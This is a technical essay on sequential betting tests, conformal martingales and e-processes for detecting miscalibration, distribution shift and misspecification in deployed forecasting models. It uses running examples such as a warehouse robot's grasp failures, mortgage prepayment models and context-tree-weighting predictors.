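The test starts with a *nonconformity score*, a number that measures how strange an observation is. For grasp times, the score could be the difference in seconds between the forecast and the actual time. The *conformal p-value* of the newest observation is the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random:

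p = (number of larger scores + V × number of equal scores) / n,

where n is the number of scores, V is again a random number between 0 and 1, and the newest score counts as equal to itself. If the first four errors were 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 seconds and the fifth is 0.7, one score is larger and one is equal, so p lies between 0.2 and 0.4. This is a randomised PIT value, counted from the top, with the record of past scores in place of a forecast.

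*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that these p-values are independent and uniform by arguing backwards in time. Suppose we know the first n scores but not their order. If the data are exchangeable, each score is equally likely to be the latest, so the latest p-value is uniform. Once we learn which score came last and set it aside, the other n − 1 scores are still in random order, so the previous p-value is also uniform, whatever the latest one was. The same step can be repeated back to the first observation.

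A betting function then turns the p-values into a *conformal test martingale*. Prinster and colleagues use

g(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε equal to −1, 0 or 1.

Setting ε to −1 bets on small p-values, which mean recent observations are stranger than earlier ones. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so nine in a row raise it from 1 to 20.7. Setting ε to 1 bets on large p-values, and setting it to 0 places no bet. The bettor spreads the wealth over the three choices and moves some of it between them as results come in.

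An alarm from this test is evidence that the scores have changed, for better or worse. When more boxes arrive, for example, the scores change even though the robot's forecasts remain correct. If the score is the distance between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), a successful box grasp scores 0.05. The share of grasps with that score rises from 47.5% to 76%, so the bettor can make money and the test will probably raise an alarm over a harmless change. PITMonitor, the detector Farran proposes, tests for any shift in the distribution of PIT values, so it too may raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated.

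The test does not flag the slightly wrong model, but it also misses a badly wrong one. If the failure rate has been 0.20 from the first grasp, the order of the failures contains no evidence against the model. The engineers could detect the error by including scores from acceptance tests in which the rate was still 0.10, because the start of service would then count as a change.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) demonstrates these weaknesses in simulations. One of the classifier's two classes made up 25% of the original data. When that class made up 75% of the data from the first deployed observation onward, the conformal test martingales did not grow, although the classifier had become much less accurate. When 100 observations from the original distribution came before the change, the martingales detected it in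 only a small fraction of the 50 runs.

They also compared two slow drifts, in which the share of the class rose by five percentage points every 75 observations. It rose from 10% to 45% in the harmless drift and from 50% to 85% in the harmful one. The martingales behaved similarly in both, and they consistently detected only a sharper drift, from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points. The wealth can fall some time after a change, because the new data gradually become the standard of comparison. These runs used a single simple betting strategy and at most 100 observations from before the change, so they probably understate what conformal tests can detect with a longer record. But no betting strategy can find a fault present from the start of the record.

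### The average loss stays below a limit

Many operators care more about the consequences of errors than about whether the forecasts are exactly right. They can define a *loss* between 0 and 1 for each action, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one, or the damage as a share of the item's value. The null hypothesis is that the expected loss, given the past, never exceeds a limit r.

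After each observed loss z, the bettor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(z − r),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome and kept between 0 and 1/r. The upper limit on λ prevents the wealth from becoming negative, since even a loss of 0 leaves the factor 1 − λr. If the expected loss is at most r, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the wealth is a test supermartingale and Ville's inequality limits false alarms. With r = 0.10 and λ = 10/9, a failed grasp doubles the wealth and a successful one multiplies it by 8/9, exactly as in the bet on 0.20. But the formula also works for partial losses, and the bettor does not need to know their distribution. With the same λ, damage worth 30% of an item multiplies the wealth by 1.22.

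Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, set λ from the losses observed so far. With m for their average and s² for their variance, they use

λ = (m − r) / (s² + (m − r)²),

but never less than 0 or more than 1/(2r). The bettor therefore stakes nothing until the average loss exceeds the limit. The formula approximates the bet with the highest growth rate and is sometimes too cautious. For a robot with a limit of 0.10 and a known failure rate of 0.20, it gives a λ of 0.59, about half the best value, which lengthens the wait from 67 grasps to 82.

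Podkopaev and Ramdas had introduced this approach to deployed models four years earlier. They wanted an alarm only when a model's performance fell below its performance on the original data by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the original error rate from a fixed sample of labelled data, and a lower confidence bound on the error rate in deployment that remains valid however often they update it. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. Each bound gets half of the permitted false-alarm probability. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples gave an upper bound 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the lower bound had to rise 7.5 points above the measured error rate to trigger an alarm.

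Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the method on distorted images. They trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits and allowed its error rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Shifting the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently triggered an alarm over 50 runs, although it would hardly affect a person's ability to read them. A second model, for photographs of objects, gave a set of possible labels designed to contain the right one 90% of the time. When that rate was allowed to fall by five points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the images could rightly have raised an alarm over the other distortions too.

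When the data drift, their test applies to the *running risk*, the average expected loss since monitoring began, so a long period of low loss can hide a recent increase. If a robot with a limit of 0.15 makes 10,000 grasps at a failure rate of 0.10 and the rate then rises to 0.20, the running risk takes another 10,000 grasps to reach the limit. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the expected loss has exceeded the limit at any step, without requiring the observations to be independent.

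In one of their experiments, a classifier trained on photographs of objects had to flag pictures of house numbers as outliers. The share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The classifier flagged a picture when its uncertainty exceeded a cut-off, and the monitor tested many cut-offs in parallel, each with its own wealth. The limits on the error rate and the probability of a false alarm were both 10%. The wealth test took 563 steps on average to detect that a cut-off had become unacceptable, and no cut-off had a false alarm in 50 trials. An alarm that went off when the plain average of all losses exceeded the limit took 408 steps, but 4% of the cut-offs broke the false-alarm limit. A test built from the type of confidence bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas use for drifting data took 807 steps.

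Using only the last 50 observations made the plain average much faster but much less reliable. Its delay fell to 77 steps, and 71% of the cut-offs broke the false-alarm limit. The wealth test took 349 steps, still with no false alarms. Two datasets with natural drift, satellite images and measurements from a ship's turbine, ranked the methods in the same order. The guarantee allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, so the wealth test was more cautious than it had to be. The guarantee applies to each cut-off separately, so it does not cover an operator who keeps switching to whichever cut-off currently looks best.

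With a limit of 0.15 and the best bet, a loss test detects the stable failure rate of 0.20 after about 330 grasps. It does not detect the change to more boxes or the true rate of 0.103, because both leave the failure rate well under the limit. It also misses any forecast error that does not raise the average loss above the limit. A robot that forecasts 0.10 and fails 14% of the time passes, and so does one that fails on nearly every rare item but does well on the rest.

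A loss test can also raise an alarm when the forecasts are right. Suppose the loss is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. For correct forecasts of 0.10, the expected score is 0.09. If harder items arrive and the model correctly forecasts 0.20 for them, the expected score rises to 0.16. If the model wrongly keeps forecasting 0.10, it rises to 0.17. Of that 0.08 increase, 0.07 comes from the harder items and 0.01 from the error in the forecasts. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the general decomposition, which separates calibration error from the uncertainty in the outcomes. The logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, has no upper limit, so it does not fit this kind of test without further assumptions.

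The table compares the tests in the three situations. "No alarm" means the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, and the waiting times assume the best bet.

| Null hypothesis | True rate 0.20, forecast 0.10, stable | More boxes, forecasts correct | True rate 0.103, forecast 0.10 | Needs outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecasts are correct | Alarm after about 67 grasps | No alarm | Alarm after about 60,000 grasps | Yes |
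| Nothing has changed | No alarm | Probable alarm | No alarm | Only if the score uses them |
| The failure rate is at most 0.15 | Alarm after about 330 grasps | No alarm | No alarm | Yes |

Outcomes, or *labels*, are easy to get for a grasp but expensive or slow to get in fields such as medicine. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas works even when only some cases have labels or the labels arrive late. A conformal test needs no labels if its score depends only on the inputs, such as how far a new item is from the most similar earlier ones. But such a test cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If the slicker packaging looks the same to the robot's camera, for example, the monitor can detect the change only from failed grasps.

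### Adapting to harmless changes in the inputs

The WATCH system of Prinster and colleagues keeps the conformal approach but is designed to avoid alarms over harmless changes in the inputs. It gives more weight to past observations whose inputs resemble the current ones. When boxes go from 50% to 80% of the grasps, each earlier box gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each earlier bag a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The monitor then ranks the newest score against the weighted record, which has the same mix of items as the new data. The null hypothesis is now that outcomes depend on inputs as before and that the weights are correct. In practice, the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones, so poorly estimated weights can also cause an alarm.

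A second conformal test runs alongside the main one and uses only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main test starts to adjust its weights. Together, the two tests give a rough diagnosis. If only the main test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, Prinster and colleagues conclude that the inputs have moved too far from the earlier data for reweighting to work. This diagnosis can mislead when the inputs and their relation to outcomes change at once. If a supplier sends more bags and also makes them slicker, both tests may raise an alarm, and the diagnosis would be a change in the inputs alone.

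Prinster and colleagues tested the system on datasets about superconductors, bicycle rentals and medical spending. They introduced a harmless shift in the inputs after 500 of 3,000 observations and repeated each experiment 200 times. On all three datasets, the average wealth of the standard conformal test crossed the alarm threshold, while that of the weighted test stayed below it. On mildly distorted images, the weighted test cut unnecessary alarms from 25.4 to 7.3 for handwritten digits and from 34.3 to 12.2 for photographs. It missed slightly more harmful changes, 2.9 against 2.4 for digits and 6.6 against 5.9 for photographs.

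When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted test was also faster than tracking the loss. With the false-alarm probability limited to 1%, its average delays on the three datasets were 176, 183 and 121 observations, compared with 985, 685 and 514 for the corresponding loss test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The loss test has to show that errors have increased and needs extra labelled data to establish their original level, whereas the conformal test only has to show that the scores have changed. The conference summary of *WATCH* likens a monitor with too many false alarms to the boy who cried wolf. For that reason, an operator who responds only to rising losses may prefer the slower test.

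### A narrower hypothesis for loans

A monitor can also avoid irrelevant alarms by testing only the part of the model that matters for a particular decision. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) does this for models that forecast whether borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance, and the number of early repayments exceeds the forecast. The model may still be right about which borrowers are most likely to repay early. In that case, the lender only needs to adjust the overall level of the forecasts rather than review the whole model.

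Xu works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If θ is the log-odds that the model forecasts for a loan, the true log-odds are

α + βθ.

The intercept α raises or lowers the forecasts for all loans together. The slope β describes how strongly differences between forecasts correspond to differences in outcomes. The forecasts are correct if α is 0 and β is 1.

The monitor takes the number of repayments each month as given and tests only which loans they came from. Suppose two loans have forecast odds of 0.01 and 0.03, and exactly one of them is repaid. With a slope of 1, the probability that it is the second loan is 0.03/0.04, or 75%. If a wave of refinancing triples the odds of both loans, this probability stays the same because the factor of three cancels. If the slope falls to 0.5, the probability drops to 63%. The bettor can therefore bet on a lower slope without knowing the month's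 intercept, α, and multiply the results from month to month. The method assumes that borrowers repay independently given that intercept.

Xu applied the monitor to loans from Freddie Mac, a US mortgage company, with 20,000 loans in each monthly sample. The slope was 0.76 when monitoring began, and the null hypothesis allowed anything down to 0.646. Between January 2016 and August 2025, the main slope test raised no alarm for a model retrained every year or for one left unchanged since 2015. A companion test of the overall level raised an alarm for both in January 2018. On this evidence, the lender should have adjusted the level of the forecasts and kept the models. However, another of Xu's tests, which looks for any change in the slope, found in April 2018 that the unchanged model's slope had declined. The main test raised no alarm despite this decline because the evidence never ruled out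 a slope of 0.646 or higher.

In simulations, a repeatedly restarted version of the slope test raised no alarms when only the overall level or the mix of loans changed. A CUSUM detector applied to the scores raised alarms in 81% of runs after a large change in level and in 74% after a change in the mix. But when the slope fell to 0.55, well below the tolerance, the slope test had a median delay of 45 months, compared with 16 for CUSUM. It therefore missed the target Xu had set in advance, a delay at most half that of the best rival. Part of the difference arises because the slope test does not respond to some changes that CUSUM detects. CUSUM also raised an alarm in 98.5% of runs in which the slope fell only to 0.85, which the tolerance allows.

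Xu chose the main slope statistic after seeing the results on the real loans. Neither it nor the statistic registered in advance raised an alarm after 2016. On the earlier data, the preregistered statistic raised an alarm in March 2005 for a model left unchanged since 2003, but the statistic chosen later did not.

Testing the same hypothesis alone would not be enough for the warehouse robot. If slicker packaging doubled the odds of failure for every item, more grasps would fail but the riskiest items would stay the same, so the slope test would not raise an alarm. The engineers would also need to test the overall failure rate, just as Xu's lender needs to test the level of repayments.

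## Testing an agent that is still learning

The tests so far treat the robot's forecasts as either right or wrong. An agent that learns on the job starts with inaccurate forecasts and improves them, so a bettor can make money betting against it even when its model is sound. A useful test has to distinguish an agent that is still learning from one that can never learn the truth.

A Bayesian agent starts with a class of candidate *environments*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. The agent gives each environment ν a prior weight w(ν), with weights that add up to 1, and forecasts with the weighted average, or *mixture*,

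ξ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x₁, …, xₙ).

As data arrive, the forecasts move towards those of the environments that have predicted well. If the class contains the true environment μ, the model is well specified, but the mixture ξ still differs from μ because it averages in the other environments.

Suppose the robot considers only two failure rates, 0.10 with a prior weight of 0.99 and 0.20 with a weight of 0.01. Its first forecast is 0.101. If the true rate is 0.20, the robot will learn this, but for about the first 100 grasps its forecasts stay closer to 0.10 than to 0.20.

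### Betting against a learner

Let a rival forecaster q bet against the robot at the odds that ξ offers. The rival's wealth after n grasps is

q(x₁, …, xₙ) / ξ(x₁, …, xₙ).

If the true rate is 0.20 and the rival bets on 0.20 throughout, its wealth reaches 20 after about 72 grasps and then approaches 100. The alarm is certain to go off, even though the robot's class contains the true rate.

By Bayes' rule, when the rival is a member of the class, its wealth equals the robot's current probability for that member divided by the prior probability. A wealth of 20 here means that the robot's probability for a rate of 0.20 has risen from 1% to 20%, so the alarm has only detected that the robot is learning.

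The 5% limit still holds on average over the prior. If someone draws an environment at random according to the prior weights and generates data from it, the data follow ξ exactly. So q/ξ is a test martingale, and Ville's inequality limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/α to α. For the robot, the chance of an alarm is 100% if the rate is 0.20 and at most 4.04% if the rate is 0.10. The weighted average is therefore at most 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 4.04%, or 5%.

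Engineers usually want a limit for the environment that their robot is actually in. Every term in the sum that defines ξ is at least zero, so ξ is at least as large as the single term for the true environment, wμ, where w is its prior weight. Therefore

q/ξ ≤ (1/w) × q/μ.

In the true environment, q/μ is a test martingale. If q/ξ reaches 1/α, then q/μ must have reached at least w/α, and the probability of that is at most α/w. With α = 0.05 and w = 0.01, this bound is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the false alarm probability at or below 5%, the engineers must raise the threshold from 20 to 1/(αw), or 2,000.

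The higher threshold delays detection when the class is wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.30 and the rival bets on it. The robot gradually settles on 0.20, the closest rate in its class, and from then on the rival's log wealth grows by 0.028 per grasp. The rival's wealth reaches 20 after about 20 grasps, while the robot still puts most of its probability on 0.10, but reaches 2,000 only after about 106.

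A wrong class and an unfinished learner become easy to tell apart with more time. If the class contains the truth, the rival's expected log wealth never exceeds ln(1/w), which is 4.6 for a weight w of 0.01. If no environment in the class predicts as well as the rival, the log wealth keeps growing.

### Continuous parameters

Most models have parameters that can take any value in a range. If the robot spreads its prior evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1, each individual rate has zero weight, so the limit α/w becomes infinite.

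A simple example shows that the failure is real. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.10 and the rival bets on exactly 0.10. If the number of failed grasps matches its expected value, the rival's wealth is about 13 after 100 grasps, 42 after 1,000 and 133 after 10,000. It grows roughly as the square root of the number of grasps, because the robot never quite finishes learning. With probability 1, the wealth eventually passes any fixed threshold, though it would typically take more than two million grasps to pass 2,000.

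The average guarantee still holds, because a rival that bets on 0.10 profits indefinitely only if the rate is exactly 0.10. More generally, with a threshold of 20, the rates at which a given rival has more than a 50% chance of causing a false alarm carry at most 10% of the prior weight. But the engineers do not know whether their robot's rate is one of them.

A threshold that rises over time can restore the guarantee for every failure rate. If the robot forecasts failure with probability (failures so far + ½)/(grasps so far + 1), its forecasts together give any sequence of n outcomes at least 1/(2√n) times the probability that the best constant rate gives it. A threshold of 20 × 2√n therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% whatever the rate. After 10,000 grasps, this threshold is 4,000. The threshold must rise faster for models with more parameters, because each parameter multiplies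 it by about √n.

### Testing the whole class

A different test avoids the prior altogether. It divides the rival's probability for the data by the highest probability that any member of the class gives them:

Eₙ = q(x₁, …, xₙ) / max ν(x₁, …, xₙ),

where the maximum runs over every environment ν in the class. The null hypothesis is now that the class contains the true environment, and the agent's own forecasts no longer appear.

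Eₙ is an e-process. If the class contains the true environment μ, the maximum is at least the data's probability under μ, so Eₙ is at most q/μ. That ratio is a test martingale under μ, so the expected value of Eₙ is at most 1 at every stopping time. The engineers can therefore raise an alarm when Eₙ reaches 20 and keep the 5% limit on false alarms for every environment in the class, whether its parameters are discrete or continuous.

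*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) introduced this approach for problems in which no other test had a proved error limit. In the basic version, the analyst splits the data in half, fits the rival to one half and compares it with the class on the other. In a sequential test, the analyst can instead refit the rival to all earlier observations before each new one. The analyst may pick the best member of the class in hindsight, using even the latest observation, because a larger denominator only lowers the wealth. However, the analyst must fix the rival's prediction for each observation before seeing it.

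For a finite class, this test never raises an alarm later than the mixture test with the corrected threshold. If the smallest prior weight is 0.01, ξ is at least 0.01 times the maximum, so Eₙ is at least 20 whenever q/ξ reaches 2,000.

#### When the wealth grows

An alarm means that the rival has given the data at least 20 times the probability that any single member of the class gave them. Dixit and Martin (2024), in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion*, work out the long-run growth rate for independent observations. Under mild conditions, it is

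(smallest KL divergence from μ to a member of the class) − (KL divergence from μ to the rival).

The wealth grows exponentially only if the rival ends up predicting better than every member of the class. If the class contains μ, the first term is zero and the rate cannot be positive.

For example, suppose the robot's class contains every constant failure rate, but failures cluster because a dropped item often leaves the bin messy. A grasp fails with probability 0.28 after a failure and 0.08 after a success, so 10% of grasps fail overall. A rival model that uses these probabilities has a log-likelihood that grows faster than that of the best constant rate, by an average of 0.0149 nats per grasp. The evidence against the class takes about 250 grasps to reach 20. About 50 of those are needed because the rival is compared with the constant rate that fits best in hindsight.

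A rival that has to learn the two probabilities needs roughly 600 grasps. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, construct such a rival by averaging over all *first-order Markov chains*, in which the probability of the next outcome depends only on the last one. Their test divides this average by the probability of the data under the best constant rate. Learning each parameter lowers log wealth by about ½ ln n, where n is the number of observations. With two parameters, this divides the wealth by a factor on the order of 1,000 after 1,000 observations. A rival that uses the last three outcomes has eight parameters, so its wealth is divided by a factor on the order of 10¹² after the same number. If the longer memory improves the predictions, exponential growth eventually outweighs this loss.

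A rival with too short a memory can miss a pattern completely. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 forever. A rival that remembers the last two values can predict it perfectly. But each value is followed by itself half the time, so a first-order rival, which remembers only the last value, can predict no better than chance, and its wealth falls to zero. They suggest dividing the initial money among rivals with memories of every length k, in shares of 6/(π²k²). The rival that remembers two values would start with about 15% of the money and would eventually raise the alarm.

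#### The price of a guarantee for every member

The guarantee somewhat reduces the test's power. According to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), universal inference is typically about 2 to 4 times less efficient than an ordinary likelihood-ratio test when one is available. Wasserman and colleagues compared universal inference with a bootstrap test, which estimates its threshold from simulated data. Both tested whether 200 observations came from one normal distribution or a mixture of two. The bootstrap test had more power, but its false-alarm rate has no proven limit. The universal test's false-alarm rate was near zero, though 10% was allowed, and it had reasonable power only when the two distributions were well separated.

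Part of the loss comes from splitting the data, and a sequential test does not need to split it. Dixit and Martin tested whether data came from a log-concave density, one of a broad class that includes the normal density. In simulations with up to 5,000 observations, the log wealth of their sequential test grew about twice as fast as that of a version that split the data.

The maximum can also be hard to calculate. Training a neural network usually finds good parameters, but not provably the best ones. Using the probability from those parameters in the denominator could overstate the wealth and break the 5% limit. Wasserman and colleagues show that any upper bound on the maximum keeps the test valid. But a loose bound weakens the test. For discrete data, the obvious bound of 1 on any probability would keep the wealth from ever exceeding its starting value.

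### Context Tree Weighting

*Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (Ng and Ciletti, 2026) applies betting tests to Context Tree Weighting (CTW), a Bayesian method that predicts the next bit of a binary sequence from the preceding bits. Researchers have used variants of CTW as the predictive model in reinforcement-learning agents.

CTW builds its forecasts from *prediction trees*. A tree uses the most recent bit and, where needed, earlier ones to predict the next. In one of Ng and Ciletti's examples, the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was a 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and 0.5 if both were 0. Each case is a *leaf* of the tree, and CTW estimates the probability of a 1 at that leaf as (ones seen at this leaf + ½)/(bits seen at this leaf + 1).

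Context tree weighting (CTW) averages over every tree up to a maximum depth D instead of choosing one. For depth 3, there are 26 trees. At each node above the maximum depth, CTW gives a weight of ½ to stopping there and ½ to looking one bit further back. This rule lets CTW update the whole average by revising only D + 1 nodes per bit. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) uses CTW at depth 20 to score text, so it revises 21 nodes per bit, whereas there are far too many trees to update one by one.

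The same rule gives the prior weights. The simplest tree, which ignores the past, has a weight of ½. The full depth-3 tree involves seven decisions to look further back, so its weight is (½)⁷, or 1/128. *bacontrees* (2026), which describes software for such trees, lists node weights for CTW that imply the same ratio between the two trees' weights.

#### Marginal and dependence bets

Ng and Ciletti bet on the values u of a randomised probability integral transform. Their version ranks the possible outcomes from least to most probable, so a low u means the forecast gave the observed outcome a low probability.

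A *marginal* bet looks only at the current value and multiplies the wealth by

κu^(κ−1).

With κ = ½, a u of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and a u of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56, so the bet profits from surprises. A *dependence* bet compares the current value with the one s steps earlier, u′, and multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(u − 0.5)(u′ − 0.5).

With λ = 3, two values of 0.9 multiply the wealth by 1.48, while a 0.9 and a 0.1 multiply it by 0.52. This bet profits if high values tend to be followed by high values s steps later.

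Ng and Ciletti argue that the two bets detect different faults. A tree that is too shallow still learns the correct frequency of ones after each short context it can see, so its u values become uniform in the long run and a marginal bet makes no lasting profit. The error appears only as dependence between the u values. After the source changes, the learned frequencies are wrong, and a marginal bet can exploit this.

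#### The depth-3 model and the shift at step 200

In the main experiment, a depth-3 context-tree weighting (CTW) model predicted a repeating 12-bit pattern such as 110010111000. At step 200, the source switched to the same pattern in reverse. Over 20 runs, the dependence bet made large profits but did not reliably show when the switch happened. The marginal bet detected the switch.

The example pattern explains both results. The last three bits determine the next one at six of the 12 positions. At the other six, a depth-3 model can only forecast about 50:50, and the dependence bet gains from these positions throughout. When the pattern reverses, the model makes three confident mistakes in every 12 bits. For instance, it has learned that 010 is followed by a 1, but now a 0 follows. These mistakes produce the low u values that a marginal bet needs.

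The dependence bet works only if someone chooses the right lag. In a separate experiment with the unreversed pattern, a combination of bets with lags from 4 to 11 did not detect the depth-3 model's fault, but adding a bet with a lag of 12 did. A depth-12 CTW learned the pattern, and the bets against it won nothing.

Learning can also erase the evidence of a change. Ng and Ciletti ran a depth-0 CTW, which tracks only the overall frequency of ones, on a source that switched from 95% ones to 5% ones at step 100. The marginal wealth fell before the switch, rose sharply after it, and then fell to nearly zero as the model adapted, so an engineer who looked only at the final wealth would have missed the change.

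#### The XOR sequence

For patterns with no obvious lag, Ng and Ciletti use a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, as the bettor. It learns from the earlier u values and estimates the probability p that the next one will exceed ½. The wealth is multiplied by 2p if the next value exceeds ½ and by 2(1 − p) otherwise.

This bettor was tested on a sequence that starts with 20 random bits. Each later bit is the XOR of the bits 4, 13 and 17 places earlier, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A depth-3 CTW cannot represent this rule. In most of 20 runs, the transformer needed more than 1,000 steps to learn the rule and then won consistently.

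Making the tree deeper would not solve the problem well. A depth-17 tree can represent the rule, but it needs a separate leaf for each of 131,072 contexts. The sequence visits each context at most once before it repeats, so CTW would have to store the whole cycle before it could predict well. The transformer can combine distant bits directly. Ng and Ciletti think this can justify using an opaque model to audit an interpretable one.

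### Does a wealth of 20 mean that CTW is misspecified?

Ng and Ciletti treat a wealth of 20 as strong evidence, at the 5% level, that CTW is misspecified, by which they mean that the source is outside the class, such as one with a longer memory than the tree. However, Ville's inequality limits false alarms to 5% only under the assumption that every CTW forecast is exactly right. This guarantee is averaged over CTW's prior and does not ensure a 5% limit for each source in the class.

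A source that emits only zeros is a simple counterexample. Every CTW class contains this source, but CTW first forecasts a 1 with probability ½ and lowers that probability only gradually. Ng and Ciletti also propose betting with the ratio of a rival's forecast to CTW's. If the rival gives every zero probability 1, the bettor's wealth would always reach 20 at bit 128, even though the model is well specified.

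Adjusting the threshold for the tree's prior weight is not enough, because CTW also has to learn the leaf probabilities. If they were known, a threshold of 20 × 128, or 2,560, would cover every depth-3 tree. Learning them multiplies the required threshold by up to 2√m for each leaf visited m times. For the full depth-3 tree with 200 bits spread evenly over its eight leaves, the guaranteed threshold rises to about 2.6 × 10¹¹.

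Ng and Ciletti acknowledge that CTW's forecasts are biased in small samples and recommend a burn-in period before relying on the marginal test. This helps, but it only postpones the problem. If betting on the sequence of zeros starts after 1,000 bits, the rival still reaches 20 at about bit 400,000.

The paper's claim that only a change in the source can make the marginal bet win after the burn-in also needs qualifying. The paper shows that the average multiplier approaches 1 for a stable source, even if the tree is too shallow, but a test martingale needs an expected multiplier of 1 after every possible past, which is a stronger condition. If surprises come in clusters, the wealth can rise temporarily without a change in the source, although it shrinks in the long run. A profit from marginal bets therefore suggests that the source has changed, but the 5% limit does not apply to that conclusion.

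These objections concern the guarantee, and the tests may still work well in practice. Marginal and dependence bets exploit only some of the errors that CTW makes while learning, so they may cause few false alarms. Ng and Ciletti plot the wealth but do not report false-alarm rates, which could show whether this is true.

The class-wide test would provide the missing guarantee with little extra computation, because CTW already stores the necessary counts. The full depth-D tree can reproduce the predictions of every smaller tree, so the highest probability that any source in the class assigns to the data can be found by giving each D-bit context its observed frequency of ones. For the pattern 110010111000, the five preceding bits are enough to predict every bit, so a depth-5 CTW could serve as the rival. By a rough calculation, its wealth against the whole depth-3 class would pass 20 within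 about 110 bits. The chance of a false alarm would be at most 5% for every depth-3 source.

### Resetting or deepening the model

Ng and Ciletti also propose a rule for repairing CTW automatically. It starts with a depth-3 tree and tracks three wealths, each with its own threshold:

- If the wealth from marginal bets passes its threshold, the rule assumes that the source has changed and resets the model, which discards everything it has learned.
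- Otherwise, if two transformer bettors both pass their thresholds, the rule assumes that the tree is too shallow and makes it one level deeper. One of them bets on the u values and the other on conformal p-values calculated from them.

The second bettor is meant to reduce false alarms, because ranking each value against earlier ones makes the conformal test less sensitive to brief noise. Ng and Ciletti give the example of a burst of 20 ones in a sequence that is otherwise 5% ones. They suggest that, with a suitable threshold, the test could ignore the burst and still detect a later, lasting change to 80% ones. But they choose that threshold by looking at the plots, so it has no error limit of its own.

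None of their experiments uses the repair rule. As written, the rule does not return the wealth to 1 after a repair, so wealth still above the threshold would trigger another reset at the next bit. Restarting the wealth at 1 after each reset would fix this, but every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. Ng and Ciletti note that the rule also has no waiting period, so it could alter the model again before the model has had time to learn. They suggest keeping old models and trying them first after a shift, which would help if the source returns to an earlier pattern.

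A method from Wasserman and colleagues could limit the risk of making the tree too deep. It tests nested classes in order and moves to a larger class only after rejecting the current one. For CTW, the engineers would run a class-wide test for depth 3, then depth 4, and so on. The tree can become deeper than necessary only if the test rejects the first class that contains the truth, which has at most a 5% chance of happening, however many depths the engineers try. This guarantee assumes a stable source. If the source keeps changing, no depth is sufficient, and the procedure could keep adding levels when the model needs a reset.

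## Testing a world model while the agent acts

The grasps in a robot's log depend on which items it chose to pick up, and those choices depend on how earlier grasps went. If the robot learns from a few failures to prefer boxes to bags, its overall failure rate falls, although its forecasts for both remain correct. A test for any change could then raise an alarm, as it could when the warehouse stocked more boxes, though here the robot caused the change.

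A *world model* predicts how the environment responds to actions, and the agent uses it to plan. A monitor should compare each real outcome with the model's forecast for the action the agent took. The null hypothesis is therefore that, at every step, the outcome's distribution given the past and the action taken is the one the model predicts.

This hypothesis does not restrict the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. The policy may depend on past outcomes and even on the monitor's wealth, because each bet is fair for whatever action the agent has just chosen.

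### World models that give probabilities

If the model gives a probability for each outcome, the monitor bets as before but has to decide what the bets should depend on. Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. According to the model, a move succeeds with probability 0.75, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. In reality a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%.

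If the agent moves left and right equally often, the two errors cancel and 75% of moves succeed overall, exactly as forecast. A monitor that uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome, and not the direction of the move, can't detect the wind however long it runs.

When the agent chooses left 90% of the time, such a monitor takes about 1,200 steps on average to detect the wind. A monitor that learns separate bets for every cell, action and result takes about 2,100, because it has to learn the effect of the same wind separately in each cell. Kurečka and colleagues let the bets depend on the forecast probability and the agent's position, which cuts the delay to about 350 steps. An ideal bettor who knew the wind would need about 130.

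Their model also allows for small errors, since the success probability can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. For a move to the right, the bettor could place a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. Over that range, the expected multiplier is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the false-alarm limit holds. If the agent always moved right in the wind, this bet would reach a wealth of 20 after about 67 steps.

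### World models that can only be sampled

Many world models are simulators. They can generate possible outcomes, but nobody can calculate the probability of a particular one. *Twin* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own simulator while it plays an unfamiliar game, and revises it until it exactly reproduces the result of every logged move. This check is sensible if the same move always has the same result. But a grasp can succeed or fail by chance, so even a perfect simulator would not reproduce the log exactly.

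*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses a collection of simulators to choose bets about a robot's real average performance. A poor simulator makes the estimate less precise but does not invalidate it, so the method does not show whether a simulator is accurate.

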